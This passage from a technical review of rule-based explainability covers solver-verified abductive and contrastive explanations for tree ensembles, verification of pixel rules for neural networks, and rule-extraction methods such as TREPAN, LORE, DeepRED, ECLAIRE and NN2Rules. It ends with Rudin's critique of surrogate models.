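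### Turning the model into constraints

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. To use one, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into constraints. Each yes-or-no feature becomes a variable that is true or false, and each path from the top of a tree to a leaf fixes that tree's score. The amphibian tree has two paths:

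tail → r1 = −0.0547

not tail → r1 = 0.0079

The total for a class is the sum of its trees' scores, so here the amphibian total v1 is just r1. The model predicts "reptile", class 7, when v7 is greater than each of v1 to v6. To test a rule for this prediction, the solver looks for values that satisfy

rule and model and not (v7 > v1 and v7 > v2 and ... and v7 > v6)

Any solution is a counterexample, an input that satisfies the rule's conditions but that the model does not classify as "reptile". If the solver proves that no solution exists, the rule holds for every input.

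Larger models need more constraints, but the method is the same. A numerical feature gets one variable for each threshold in the trees, such as "age below 30". A feature with several categories gets one variable per category and a constraint that exactly one of them is true.

### Dropping conditions one at a time

The deletion algorithm turns these tests into an abductive explanation:

1. Start with all of the input's feature values as conditions.
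2. Remove one condition and ask the solver whether any input that satisfies the rest gets another class.
3. If one does, put the condition back. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Do the same for every other condition.

One pass is enough. If a condition is necessary at some point, removing others later only lets in more inputs, so it remains necessary.

For the pit viper, the ten features that the model doesn't use drop out immediately. Without "no feathers", the bird score could reach 0.2853, above the reptile score of 0.0290, so this condition stays. "No milk", "backbone", "no fins" and "not six legs" also stay, because removing them would let a rival score reach 0.3615, 0.1088, 0.1946 and 0.1842, respectively.

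Once these five conditions hold, the scores for bird, bug, fish, invertebrate and mammal all lie between −0.0552 and −0.0537. The reptile score is never below −0.0445, so it beats all five even if the animal is harmless. Only "amphibian" could still win. If the animal has a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547 and "reptile" wins. If it has no tail, the amphibian score is 0.0079 and "reptile" wins only if the animal is venomous. There are therefore two abductive explanations:

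- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, **tail**
- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, **venomous**

Both rules are exactly valid, and removing any condition from either would make it invalid. The order in which the algorithm tests the conditions determines which rule it returns. If it tests "venomous" before "tail", it drops "venomous" and then has to keep "tail". Ignatiev and colleagues print the version with "tail". Their rule includes "legs = 0", the snake's own value, although it would still hold with any number except six.

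Some explanations are much shorter. When the model classifies a bear as a mammal, "gives milk" alone guarantees that prediction, because no other class can then score as high as 0.3615.

### When there are many correct rules

In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) counted the abductive explanations for decisions by random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote on the class. On 19 datasets, with forests of 9 to 100 trees, the average number of explanations per decision ranged from 1 to 761. The highest average came from a forest of only 16 trees on a dataset with 34 features.

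A single rule may not show every feature a model relies on. A reader who sees only the "tail" rule for the pit viper cannot tell that the model also uses venom. Likewise, an auditor who finds no mention of race in one abductive explanation cannot conclude that the others omit it too. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys methods for deciding whether a feature occurs in at least one explanation of a prediction.

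Another remedy is to combine the explanations. Ji and Darwiche compute a "complete reason", a single formula from which all of them follow. For the pit viper, it is the five shared conditions together with "tail or venomous". *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) instead gives each feature a weight equal to the share of abductive explanations that contain it. The five shared features would each get a weight of 1, and tail and venom would each get 1/2. These weights are easy to read, but they don't show that tail and venom can substitute for each other.

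### Changes that reverse the prediction

The table also gives every contrastive explanation for the pit viper, meaning every minimal set of features whose values could change the prediction. Feathers, milk, fins, six legs or the lack of a backbone would each be enough alone. Removing only the tail would not, because the venomous snake's score of 0.0290 still exceeds the amphibian's 0.0079, and neither would removing only the venom, because the amphibian score stays at −0.0547. Removing both changes the prediction to amphibian. The pit viper therefore has six contrastive explanations, five with one feature each and one with both tail and venom.

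Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A rule is guaranteed exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If a rule leaves out all the features of a contrastive explanation, those features can change and reverse the prediction while the rule's conditions still hold. Including at least one feature from each prevents this, because the features left free never include a whole contrastive explanation.

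A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. For the pit viper, five of the contrastive explanations are single features, so every rule must include all five. A rule must also include either tail or venom to hit the contrastive explanation that pairs them, which gives the same two rules as before.

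Solvers use this duality to find the shortest guaranteed rule. They choose the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far, and test whether it guarantees the prediction. If it doesn't, they use the counterexample to find a new contrastive explanation and try again. The first set that passes is the shortest possible, because every guaranteed rule must also include a feature from each of those explanations. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case.

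A contrastive explanation names features to change but does not always specify their new values. Ji and Darwiche describe an overweight patient with blood type A whom a classifier considers susceptible to a disease. One contrastive explanation consists of weight and blood type. Changing these to normal weight and type O would reverse the decision, but changing them to underweight and type AB would not. Ji and Darwiche also found that, on every dataset, the smallest change that reversed a decision involved fewer than two features on average.

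### Checking and repairing a rule from another source

A solver can also check a rule produced by Anchors, another program or a person. This takes a single test, and if the rule fails, the solver returns a counterexample. Ignatiev and colleagues checked anchors for boosted trees on five datasets and found counterexamples to between 3% and 99.7% of them, depending on the dataset. The models had 50 trees per class, each three levels deep, and an average check took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds.

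To repair a faulty rule, Ignatiev and colleagues run the deletion algorithm on the whole input but test the features outside the rule first. This makes those features more likely to be dropped, so it tends to preserve the original conditions. For the pit viper's anchor, the repair keeps "no milk" and "no fins", drops hair and teeth, and adds the missing conditions. The method does not guarantee the smallest change to the rule. The same algorithm can shorten a valid rule that may be too long by starting from the rule's conditions instead of the whole input.

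Repairs usually make rules longer. On German credit data with 21 features, anchors averaged 2.2 conditions. After Ignatiev and colleagues repaired or shortened them, they averaged 9.0, while the shortest valid rules averaged 6.3. On loan data, where few anchors were faulty, the average rose only from 1.3 to 1.4. Repairs took between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds on average, while finding the shortest rule took up to 63 seconds.

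### Excluding impossible inputs

Some conditions are there only to exclude inputs that could never occur. "Not six legs" is in the pit viper's rule because the solver considers animals with both a backbone and six legs. No such animal exists, so it is reasonable to add the constraint

not (backbone and six legs)

"Backbone" then implies "not six legs", and both rules shrink from six conditions to five. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* counts the fact that such assumptions are explicit and can be checked as an advantage of solvers. Checking them matters because a rule proved under a false assumption may fail on real inputs.

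### Allowing some exceptions

Another way to shorten a rule is to accept a known rate of exceptions. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set F of the input's features for which

P( f(z) = c | z agrees with x on F ) ≥ δ

Here δ is the required precision, called τ in the description of Anchors. Marques-Silva describes these explanations as giving up some rigour to get shorter rules.

Among animals that meet the pit viper's five shared conditions, the model predicts "reptile" for three of the four combinations of tail and venom. If all combinations of the seven answers are equally likely, the five conditions therefore have a precision of exactly 3/4, which is enough if δ is 0.75. Anchors is designed to find the same kind of rule but estimates the precision from samples. Calculating the precision exactly removes the sampling error, but the result still depends on the assumed distribution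 of inputs.

The deletion algorithm no longer works reliably in a single pass. One example is the two-of-three classifier with the input 110, δ = 0.7 and all inputs equally likely. Removing x1 = 1 or x2 = 1 from the full set of conditions lowers the precision to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps both. It then removes x3 = 0, which leaves the precision at 1, and returns "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". But "x1 = 1" alone has a precision of 3/4, which exceeds δ. Each test is also harder in general, because the algorithm must count exceptions instead of finding one.

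### How the difficulty depends on the model

For a single decision tree, a program can test a rule by checking that every leaf reachable by inputs that satisfy the rule gives the same class. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that this test takes polynomial time, so the running time grows manageably with the size of the tree. The test is useful even for a model this simple because the path an input takes through the tree, though already a valid rule, can contain any number of unnecessary conditions, as Marques-Silva points out.

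Linear models are even easier. The score is a sum with one term for each feature, so a program can calculate how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead if it took its worst value. The program sorts the features by this amount and leaves them out of the rule, smallest first, for as long as some of the lead remains. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) adapts this method to linear models that may decline to answer. When such a model does classify an input, the method finds the shortest guaranteed rule in little more time than the sorting takes. Every feature must have a minimum and a maximum, and wider ranges can make the rule longer.

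Sets of trees are much harder to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that most kinds of explanation take polynomial time to compute if the number of trees is fixed, but the running time grows like m^k for k trees with m leaves each. For 50 trees with eight leaves each, m^k is about 10^45, so the result is of little practical help.

Solvers avoid most of that work by ruling out many combinations at once. For boosted trees, the deletion algorithm needs only one test per feature, but each test is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Finding the shortest rule is probably harder still. Marques-Silva argues that these worst-case results are a poor guide to practice, because solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. The running times that Ignatiev and colleagues measured support this for models of moderate size.

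Listing every explanation takes more computation than finding one. Ji and Darwiche first convert the forest into a logical circuit, a network of "and" and "or" operations that has the same outputs. Building a basic circuit took at most 324 seconds, even for 1,000 trees with a depth of up to four. The circuit they need to list all explanations is much larger. They built it for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 datasets, but on one dataset with 21 features they used only nine trees. They note that methods that use a solver to look for a single explanation can handle the most trees.

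### Neural networks

For neural networks, researchers use verifiers, programs originally developed to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how such proofs relate to testing rules. To test a rule, the verifier holds the rule's features fixed and checks whether changing the others can produce another class. It usually considers only changes up to a set size, such as 2% of the brightness range for each pixel.

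*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) describes how a modern verifier works. The verifier calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over its rivals across all permitted inputs. It does this quickly by replacing each unit in the network with a simpler approximation that includes everything the unit could output. If the bound is positive, the rule holds. Otherwise, the verifier searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two according to whether a particular unit is active, and repeats the process for each half. The number of cases can double with every split, so the verifier stops after a set time.

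When the verifier gives up on a pixel, the usual algorithm leaves that pixel in the rule. The rule is still valid, but it may contain conditions that it doesn't need. De Palma and Urban measured the consequences on small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels:

| Non-linear units | Parameters | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the rule | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157,000 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 seconds |
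| 24,600 | 218,000 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 hours |
| 230,000 | 17.2 million | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 hours |

The permitted change differs between rows, so network size is not the only reason for the increase. For the two larger networks, the verifier found no counterexamples, so nobody knows how many of the 461 or 731 pixels the rules need. The results for the largest network are averages over only three images.

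De Palma and Urban propose setting the undecided pixels aside and letting them vary in later tests. This makes counterexamples easier to find and avoids many slow searches. For the largest network, the time fell to about 1.8 hours, and the verifier found counterexamples for 467 pixels and left 266 undecided. The 467 are the better candidates for pixels that matter, but their counterexamples may also depend on changes to undecided pixels.

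Boumazouza and colleagues save time by freeing many pixels at once. Pixels that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together, just as either "tail" or "venomous" can be dropped in the pit viper example, but not both. Their method, FAME, therefore calculates an upper limit on how much freeing each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival, and adds up these limits. In their example, the predicted class leads class 1 by 10 and class 2 by 20. Freeing three features could reduce the lead over class 1 by 2, 7 and 3, and the lead over class 2 by 8, 4 and 3. Freeing the first and third is safe, because the total reductions are at most 5 and 11. Freeing all three could reduce the lead over class 1 by 12, so the second feature stays fixed. Because FAME adds up upper limits, it may keep pixels fixed that it could have freed.

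Boumazouza and colleagues tried FAME on a network with five convolutional layers, using the same kind of photographs and a permitted change of 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, while FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image. They report that this search freed 476 pixels on average, but that the complete procedure, which should free at least as many, freed 241. With either figure, more than half of the pixels stayed in the rule.

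Rules with hundreds of pixel conditions are too long to read as sentences, though a picture of the pixels can sometimes help. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) replaces fixed values with inequalities such as "x1 ≥ 3 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1", so a rule can cover a whole region of inputs. But as the number of layers grew, the method's running time rose more steeply than that of VeriX, an established method that fixes pixel values.

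De Palma and Urban also note that their two larger networks were specially trained to be easier to verify, and that applying the method to text may require substantial changes. Llama 3, the language model that Yu and colleagues explained with anchors, has over 400 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table. These methods are far from able to prove rules for such models.

### What the guarantee covers

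A proof applies to a particular model and a stated set of inputs. For the photographs, that set contains only images very close to the original. The rule might fail on images with a completely different background, such as some of the copies that Anchors makes. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that a guarantee proved for a simpler surrogate may not hold for the original model.

The usual guarantee covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it (*Beyond Explaining Predictions*, 2026). The pit viper's reptile score is 0.0827 above the next-highest score. A harmless snake that satisfies the "tail" rule gets the same class, but its reptile score leads by only 0.0092. Someone who uses confidence to decide which cases need human review could therefore treat two inputs differently even though the same proven rule covers both.

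A rule that is proved to hold for every input can still lack mechanistic fidelity, meaning that it does not reflect the steps the model takes. Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe a simple machine that reads a word one letter at a time and accepts every five-letter word whose third letter is "b". "The third letter is b" is therefore an exactly valid rule for why it accepts "bbbbb". However, the machine is already in an accepting state after the first two letters of "bbbbb", so a trace of its steps suggests a longer explanation based on those two letters.

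## Extracting a set of rules from a whole model

An anchor or an abductive explanation accounts for one prediction. Explaining how a model behaves in general requires a surrogate, a set of rules that covers most or all inputs. Researchers have been extracting such rules from neural networks since 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules for the units inside the network and combine them into rules that relate the network's inputs to its outputs. Most of the methods in the review suit only networks with few layers.

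### Learning a tree from the model's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), introduced a pedagogical method called TREPAN, which grows a decision tree that imitates a network. An ordinary tree-learning program has only the training data, so it must choose the splits near the bottom of the tree from the few rows that get that far. TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and have the network classify them. It works as follows:

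1. Replace the labels of the training data with the network's predictions.
2. Pick the node of the tree where a further split could improve fidelity most.
3. Generate inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that node, until at least 1,000 examples are available, and choose the split that best separates the network's classes.
4. For each new branch, generate more inputs to test whether nearly all of them get the same class. If so, end the branch there.
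5. Repeat from step 2 until every branch has ended or the tree has 15 splits.

To pick the node in step 2, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which tree and network disagree:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

A branch passes the test in step 4 if, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same class. Ribeiro and colleagues later set the same standard for anchors. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it tests combinations of values that never occur in real data, as do some sampling methods for anchors.

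A split can be an m-of-n condition, which is true when at least m of its n listed conditions are true. The two-of-three classifier needs one such split, "at least 2 of x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1", whereas an ordinary tree needs five splits. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either raising m or leaving it unchanged. Here it would go from "x1 = 1" to "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and then to the full condition.

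Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learned trees from the true labels. All figures are percentages on held-out cases.

| Data | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, C4.5 tree | Accuracy, TREPAN tree | Fidelity, TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
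| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The TREPAN trees were small, with 9 to 12 splits on average, whereas C4.5 used 155 for protein-coding DNA. On the promoter data, the TREPAN tree is only three percentage points less accurate than the network, but the two disagree on one case in seven because they make different mistakes.

### A surrogate for the neighbourhood of one input

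A model's boundary between classes may be too complicated for a small tree to follow everywhere but simple near any one input. LORE, the method introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), relies on this and trains a separate tree for each prediction.

LORE first generates about 1,000 neighbours of the input, half with the same predicted class and half with the other. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with identical copies of the input, swaps values between copies, changes some values at random and keeps the copies that score best. For the half that should keep the class, the score of a copy z of input x is

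[1 if f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − distance(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

This favours copies close to the input but not identical to it. For the other half, the first term rewards copies that the model puts in a different class from the input. After ten rounds, LORE trains a decision tree on both halves.

The path that the input takes through the tree becomes the rule. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan, and the path is "age at most 25, job = clerk, income at most 900". LORE then looks for paths to the other class that require the fewest changes. Two paths require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different job, and LORE reports both as counterfactual rules.

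The rules for the original decision were much more reliable than the counterfactual ones. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, the tree matched the model's class for 96.2% of the inputs it was meant to explain. But when Guidotti and colleagues changed an input just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule, the model gave the expected class only 58.8% of the time. A rejected applicant who followed such a rule would often be rejected again. One likely reason is that the smallest sufficient change puts the input right beside the tree's cut-off, where a slight error in the cut-off matters most. Guidotti and colleagues also report a fidelity of 0.993, but they measured it on the same neighbours they used to train the tree.

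LORE gave more repeatable rules than Anchors. Guidotti and colleagues ran both methods ten times on each input and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning the features were identical. For one model of German credit data, the average was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. The gap was sometimes negligible. For the same kind of model on rearrest data, the averages were 0.71 and 0.70.

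### Substituting rules layer by layer

A neural network passes its input through one or more hidden layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to it, and the result is the unit's activation. DeepRED, a decompositional method from Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), starts from the output and works back through these layers:

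1. Run the training data through the network and record every activation.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's class from the activations in the last hidden layer, and turn the tree into rules.
3. Take each condition in those rules, such as "h2 > 0.5", and train a tree to predict from the layer before whether it holds.
4. Continue back to the input features.
5. Substitute the rules for each layer into the rules for the next, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

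Suppose step 2 gives the rule "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, the class is 1". If three rules describe when h2 > 0.5 and two describe when h1 ≤ 0.6, the substitution turns it into 3 × 2 = 6 rules. This multiplication happens at every layer. Of the 141 runs that Zilke and colleagues attempted, 65 exceeded the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours, mostly the memory limit. On images of handwritten digits, DeepRED succeeded only after a separate procedure had removed unnecessary inputs.

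DeepRED did best on a network built to compute the XOR, or parity, of eight inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network on all the others. C4.5, fitted to the network's outputs on the same inputs, did no better than chance. It adds one condition at a time, and no single input gives any information about parity, so it has no basis for choosing a condition. The network combines its inputs in small groups, and DeepRED can learn each small step from a few examples. On an artificial problem that suited decision trees, however, the black-box approach gave more faithful rules with fewer conditions.

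### How errors build up between layers

DeepRED fits each layer's rules to examples, so they can be slightly wrong, and substitution combines the errors. Consider a network with eight features that are each 0 or 1, and let all 256 inputs be equally likely. Hidden unit a is on when at least one of x1 to x4 is 1, and hidden unit b is on when at least one of x5 to x8 is 1. The network outputs 1 when both units are on. Suppose that both trees stop growing a little early:

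- For the output, the extracted rule is "if a is on, the output is 1, otherwise 0". It is wrong on the 15 inputs for which a is on and b is off, so it is right 94.1% of the time.
- For unit a, the extracted rule is "if x1, x2 or x3 is 1, a is on, otherwise off". It is wrong on the 16 inputs for which x4 is the only one of the first four features equal to 1, so it is right 93.8% of the time.

Substituting the second rule into the first gives "if x1, x2 or x3 is 1, the output is 1, otherwise 0". This combined rule is wrong on 29 inputs and right on only 88.7% of them overall. The two rules' errors cancel on only one input, where x4 is 1 and everything else is 0. With more layers, the loss of accuracy can be much larger. If a deeper network needed six such steps and each was wrong on a different 6% of inputs, the final rules would be wrong on 36%.

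### Substituting whole rules instead of conditions

ECLAIRE, from Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, needs only two fitted steps, however deep the network is. For each hidden layer, it does the following:

1. Learn rules that predict the network's final class directly from that layer's activations.
2. For each of these rules, record which training examples satisfy all its conditions together.
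3. Learn rules that predict this yes-or-no answer from the input features, and assign them the class of the original rule.

ECLAIRE then pools the rules from all layers. A new input gets the class that most of its matching rules predict, or a default class if none match. Because ECLAIRE replaces a whole conjunction at once, it doesn't have to combine each rule for one condition with each rule for another. Its running time therefore grows polynomially with the size of the network and the data, while DeepRED's can grow exponentially.

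Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an updated DeepRED and with C5.0 (a successor of C4.5) fitted to the network's predictions on the training data. Each entry gives the fidelity, number of rules and running time.

| Data | C5.0, black box | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features, with eight irrelevant ones | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
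| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
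| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had predicted this for XOR because ECLAIRE avoids nesting one approximation inside another. The small example above supports their reasoning, but nesting is probably not the whole explanation. On the larger datasets, DeepRED needed much coarser trees to finish within the six-hour limit, which would lower its fidelity even without nesting.

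The case for looking inside the network at all is weaker. Except on XOR, ECLAIRE gains at most two points over the black-box rules, needs two to ten times as many rules, and does worse on letters. It overtakes C5.0 on letters, with 64.7%, only when it can also use the raw input features as if they were another layer. C5.0 also could not query the network on new inputs, which TREPAN can do. Using the network's activations does not by itself give ECLAIRE's rules mechanistic fidelity.

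### A rule list that always agrees with the network

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) avoids the loss of fidelity by making every step exact. The method works for networks of ReLU units, the most common kind, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Every feature must have a fixed list of possible values, so Lal and Mithal sort numeric values into bins before training the network.

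Their example is a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units:

- The first computes 4 for red or 1 for yellow, plus 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, minus 5.
- The second computes 3 for red or 2 for yellow, plus 2 for small or 3 for medium or big, minus 5.

Both sums equal 1 for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and neither is positive for any other tomato. The output unit adds the two activations and subtracts 1, which gives 1 for medium and big red tomatoes and −1 for all others. It predicts "ripe" if the result is positive. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules for "ripe", "red and medium" and "red and big", and it predicts "not ripe" otherwise.

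For a larger network, NN2Rules starts by finding the combinations of feature values that guarantee that a unit in the first layer is on or off, whatever the other features are. It stores each combination as a rule, together with a formula for the unit's output when the rule holds. The formula is a weighted sum of the features if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For a unit in the next layer, NN2Rules joins the rules of the units that feed into it and takes a weighted sum of their formulas. The result is again a weighted sum of the original features, so the same procedure can split it into "on" and "off" cases, which at the output are the two classes.

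The final list agrees with the network on every possible input, but it can be very long. Lal and Mithal used networks with only nine hidden units. One of them predicted income and had 108,864 possible inputs, and its list contained 12,802 rules for the positive class. Keeping only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example lowered fidelity to 99.2%.

Exact agreement is most useful where the network is wrong, because a surrogate with high overall fidelity can still be a poor tool for finding out why a model fails. Lal and Mithal also trained a simplified TREPAN tree, without the extra queries, and measured its fidelity separately on the test cases that the network misclassified. On the income data, fidelity was 94.9% on all cases and 85.5% on the errors. On data about cars, it was 95.1% on all cases and 38.5% on the errors, although the published fractions suggest that there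 were only 13 errors. A network's errors often come from patterns that it learned wrongly, and a tree fitted to the same training data may not pick up those patterns.

### Why the number of rules can grow exponentially

Some of the growth comes from combining units. If p units feed into another and each has n rules, there are n^p ways to pick one rule from each, or a million for six units with ten rules each. Lal and Mithal avoid most of these combinations by listing every rule's features in the same order. Two rules can then both hold only if one is the beginning of the other, and combining two lists of n rules gives at most 2n. But if colour comes first, the method has to split a rule about size alone, such as "big", into "red and big" and "yellow and big".

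The rest of the growth comes from the function the network computes, so no method that extracts exact conjunctive rules can avoid it. Parity is the extreme case. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, so an exact rule must fix all n features and covers only one input. Describing when the output is 1 therefore takes 2^(n−1) rules, which is 128 for eight features and 524,288 for 20. The most accurate rule set that DeepRED extracted for the eight-input network also had 128 rules, each with eight conditions.

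Even simple functions can require very long lists of rules. The two-of-three classifier needs three rules, but a classifier that outputs 1 when at least 11 of 21 features are 1 needs 352,716. TREPAN could represent that function with a single m-of-n split. A long list may therefore mean only that conjunctions are poorly suited to expressing what the model does.

### How hard it is to check an extracted rule

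Extracted rules are often approximate, so a user may want to verify them. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A program can therefore check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method can quickly confirm every rule that holds. The result also covers m-of-n rules, rules whose conditions are linear inequalities, and rules stating that the output never falls as certain inputs rise.

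The proof turns 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a rule. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three options, such as "p or q or not r". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Wurm constructs a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only when its inputs satisfy every clause. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then valid exactly when the 3SAT problem has no solution. A fast way to check all such rules would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

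Wurm also considers whether a set of rules is consistent (some network could obey all of them) and whether it is exhaustive (it determines the output for every input). For ordinary rules about ranges of values, both questions are co-NP-hard, so they are at least as hard as checking a single rule.

Wurm also proves that if a ReLU network computes numbers from continuous inputs, no finite set of range, linear or m-of-n rules can completely determine its output unless the output is constant. One can always shift the function slightly somewhere without breaking any rule. The theorem does not apply to NN2Rules, which only has to reproduce a class on a finite set of inputs.

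Like the hardness results for sets of trees, these concern the worst case, and many checks take only seconds in practice.

### Rules from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from the attention layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The rules predict when a feature, a recurring pattern of activations inside the network, becomes active. Friedman and colleagues found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of parts.

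The basic rule has two conditions, one on an earlier token and one on the current token. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. Friedman and colleagues calculated from the network's weights which pairs of tokens should activate each feature. They kept the strongest pairs and predicted that the feature would be active whenever any of them occurred. About 100 such rules described a majority of the features well, but features in higher layers needed more rules and were harder to predict. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly with 100 random passages that did not activate it. It left out weak activations, where rules would be most likely to fail.

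Some features also need exceptions. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" more likely as the next word, but "Montreal" makes it less likely. Someone who reads only passages that activate the feature would probably miss this exception, because it appears only where the feature is inactive. Friedman and colleagues variously give the share of features with exceptions as over a fourth, over a third and a majority, so it is unclear how common they are. They also found a few features that depend on whether one word occurs more often than another, which simple conjunctions express badly.

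Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, obtained an exact rule, but from a small transformer trained for the purpose. It learned to predict successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule, in this case XOR. Gray removed one entry of the rule's truth table from everything the network was directly trained to predict. A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing entry, and an analysis of its internal circuit confirmed that it computed XOR exactly. The extracted rule therefore describes this network's computation better than its direct training examples do.

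Friedman and colleagues describe individual features inside a language model, and Gray's network performs a single, very simple task, so neither result is a surrogate for a language model's answers.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should train an interpretable model from the start rather than build a surrogate. A surrogate that agreed with the model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate misrepresents the original somewhere. A surrogate also gives people two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Rudin recommends calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

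For data with meaningful features, Rudin considers it a myth that following this advice means giving up much accuracy. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest. It requires more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Another example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

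The results in this section bear on Rudin's argument, although the methods were not designed to answer it. NN2Rules shows that a surrogate can agree with the original model everywhere and still not be a usable replacement, since nobody can take in 12,802 rules. People may reasonably want a short, imperfect summary alongside the original.

Rudin objects that users cannot tell which of a surrogate's answers are wrong, but they can check this simply by running both models on the case in question, as *ReasonX* does. The more serious problem is that the surrogate may rely on different features from the model, which this check doesn't reveal.

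The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In all four of Craven and Shavlik's tests, both the network and the tree extracted from it were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, the directly learned tree was 71.0% accurate and the extracted tree 81.8%. Training a black box first can therefore be a good way to get an interpretable model, which fits Rudin's view that black boxes are useful while exploring a problem. The comparison is old, though, and the heart data contain only 303 patients, so a modern rule learner might do as well without the network. The evidence for a gap is stronger in letter recognition, where the network of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues was 95% accurate and the C5.0 rules learned directly from the data only 63.1%, although that comparison included no other direct rule learner.

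Finally, the person who needs an explanation often can't choose the model. Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE with court cases in mind, and also companies that need to stress-test a product component. Telling a defendant that the court should have used a simpler model does not explain the score it used. But a surrogate can mislead in this situation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race directly, and that a linear model fitted to its scores cannot show whether it does.

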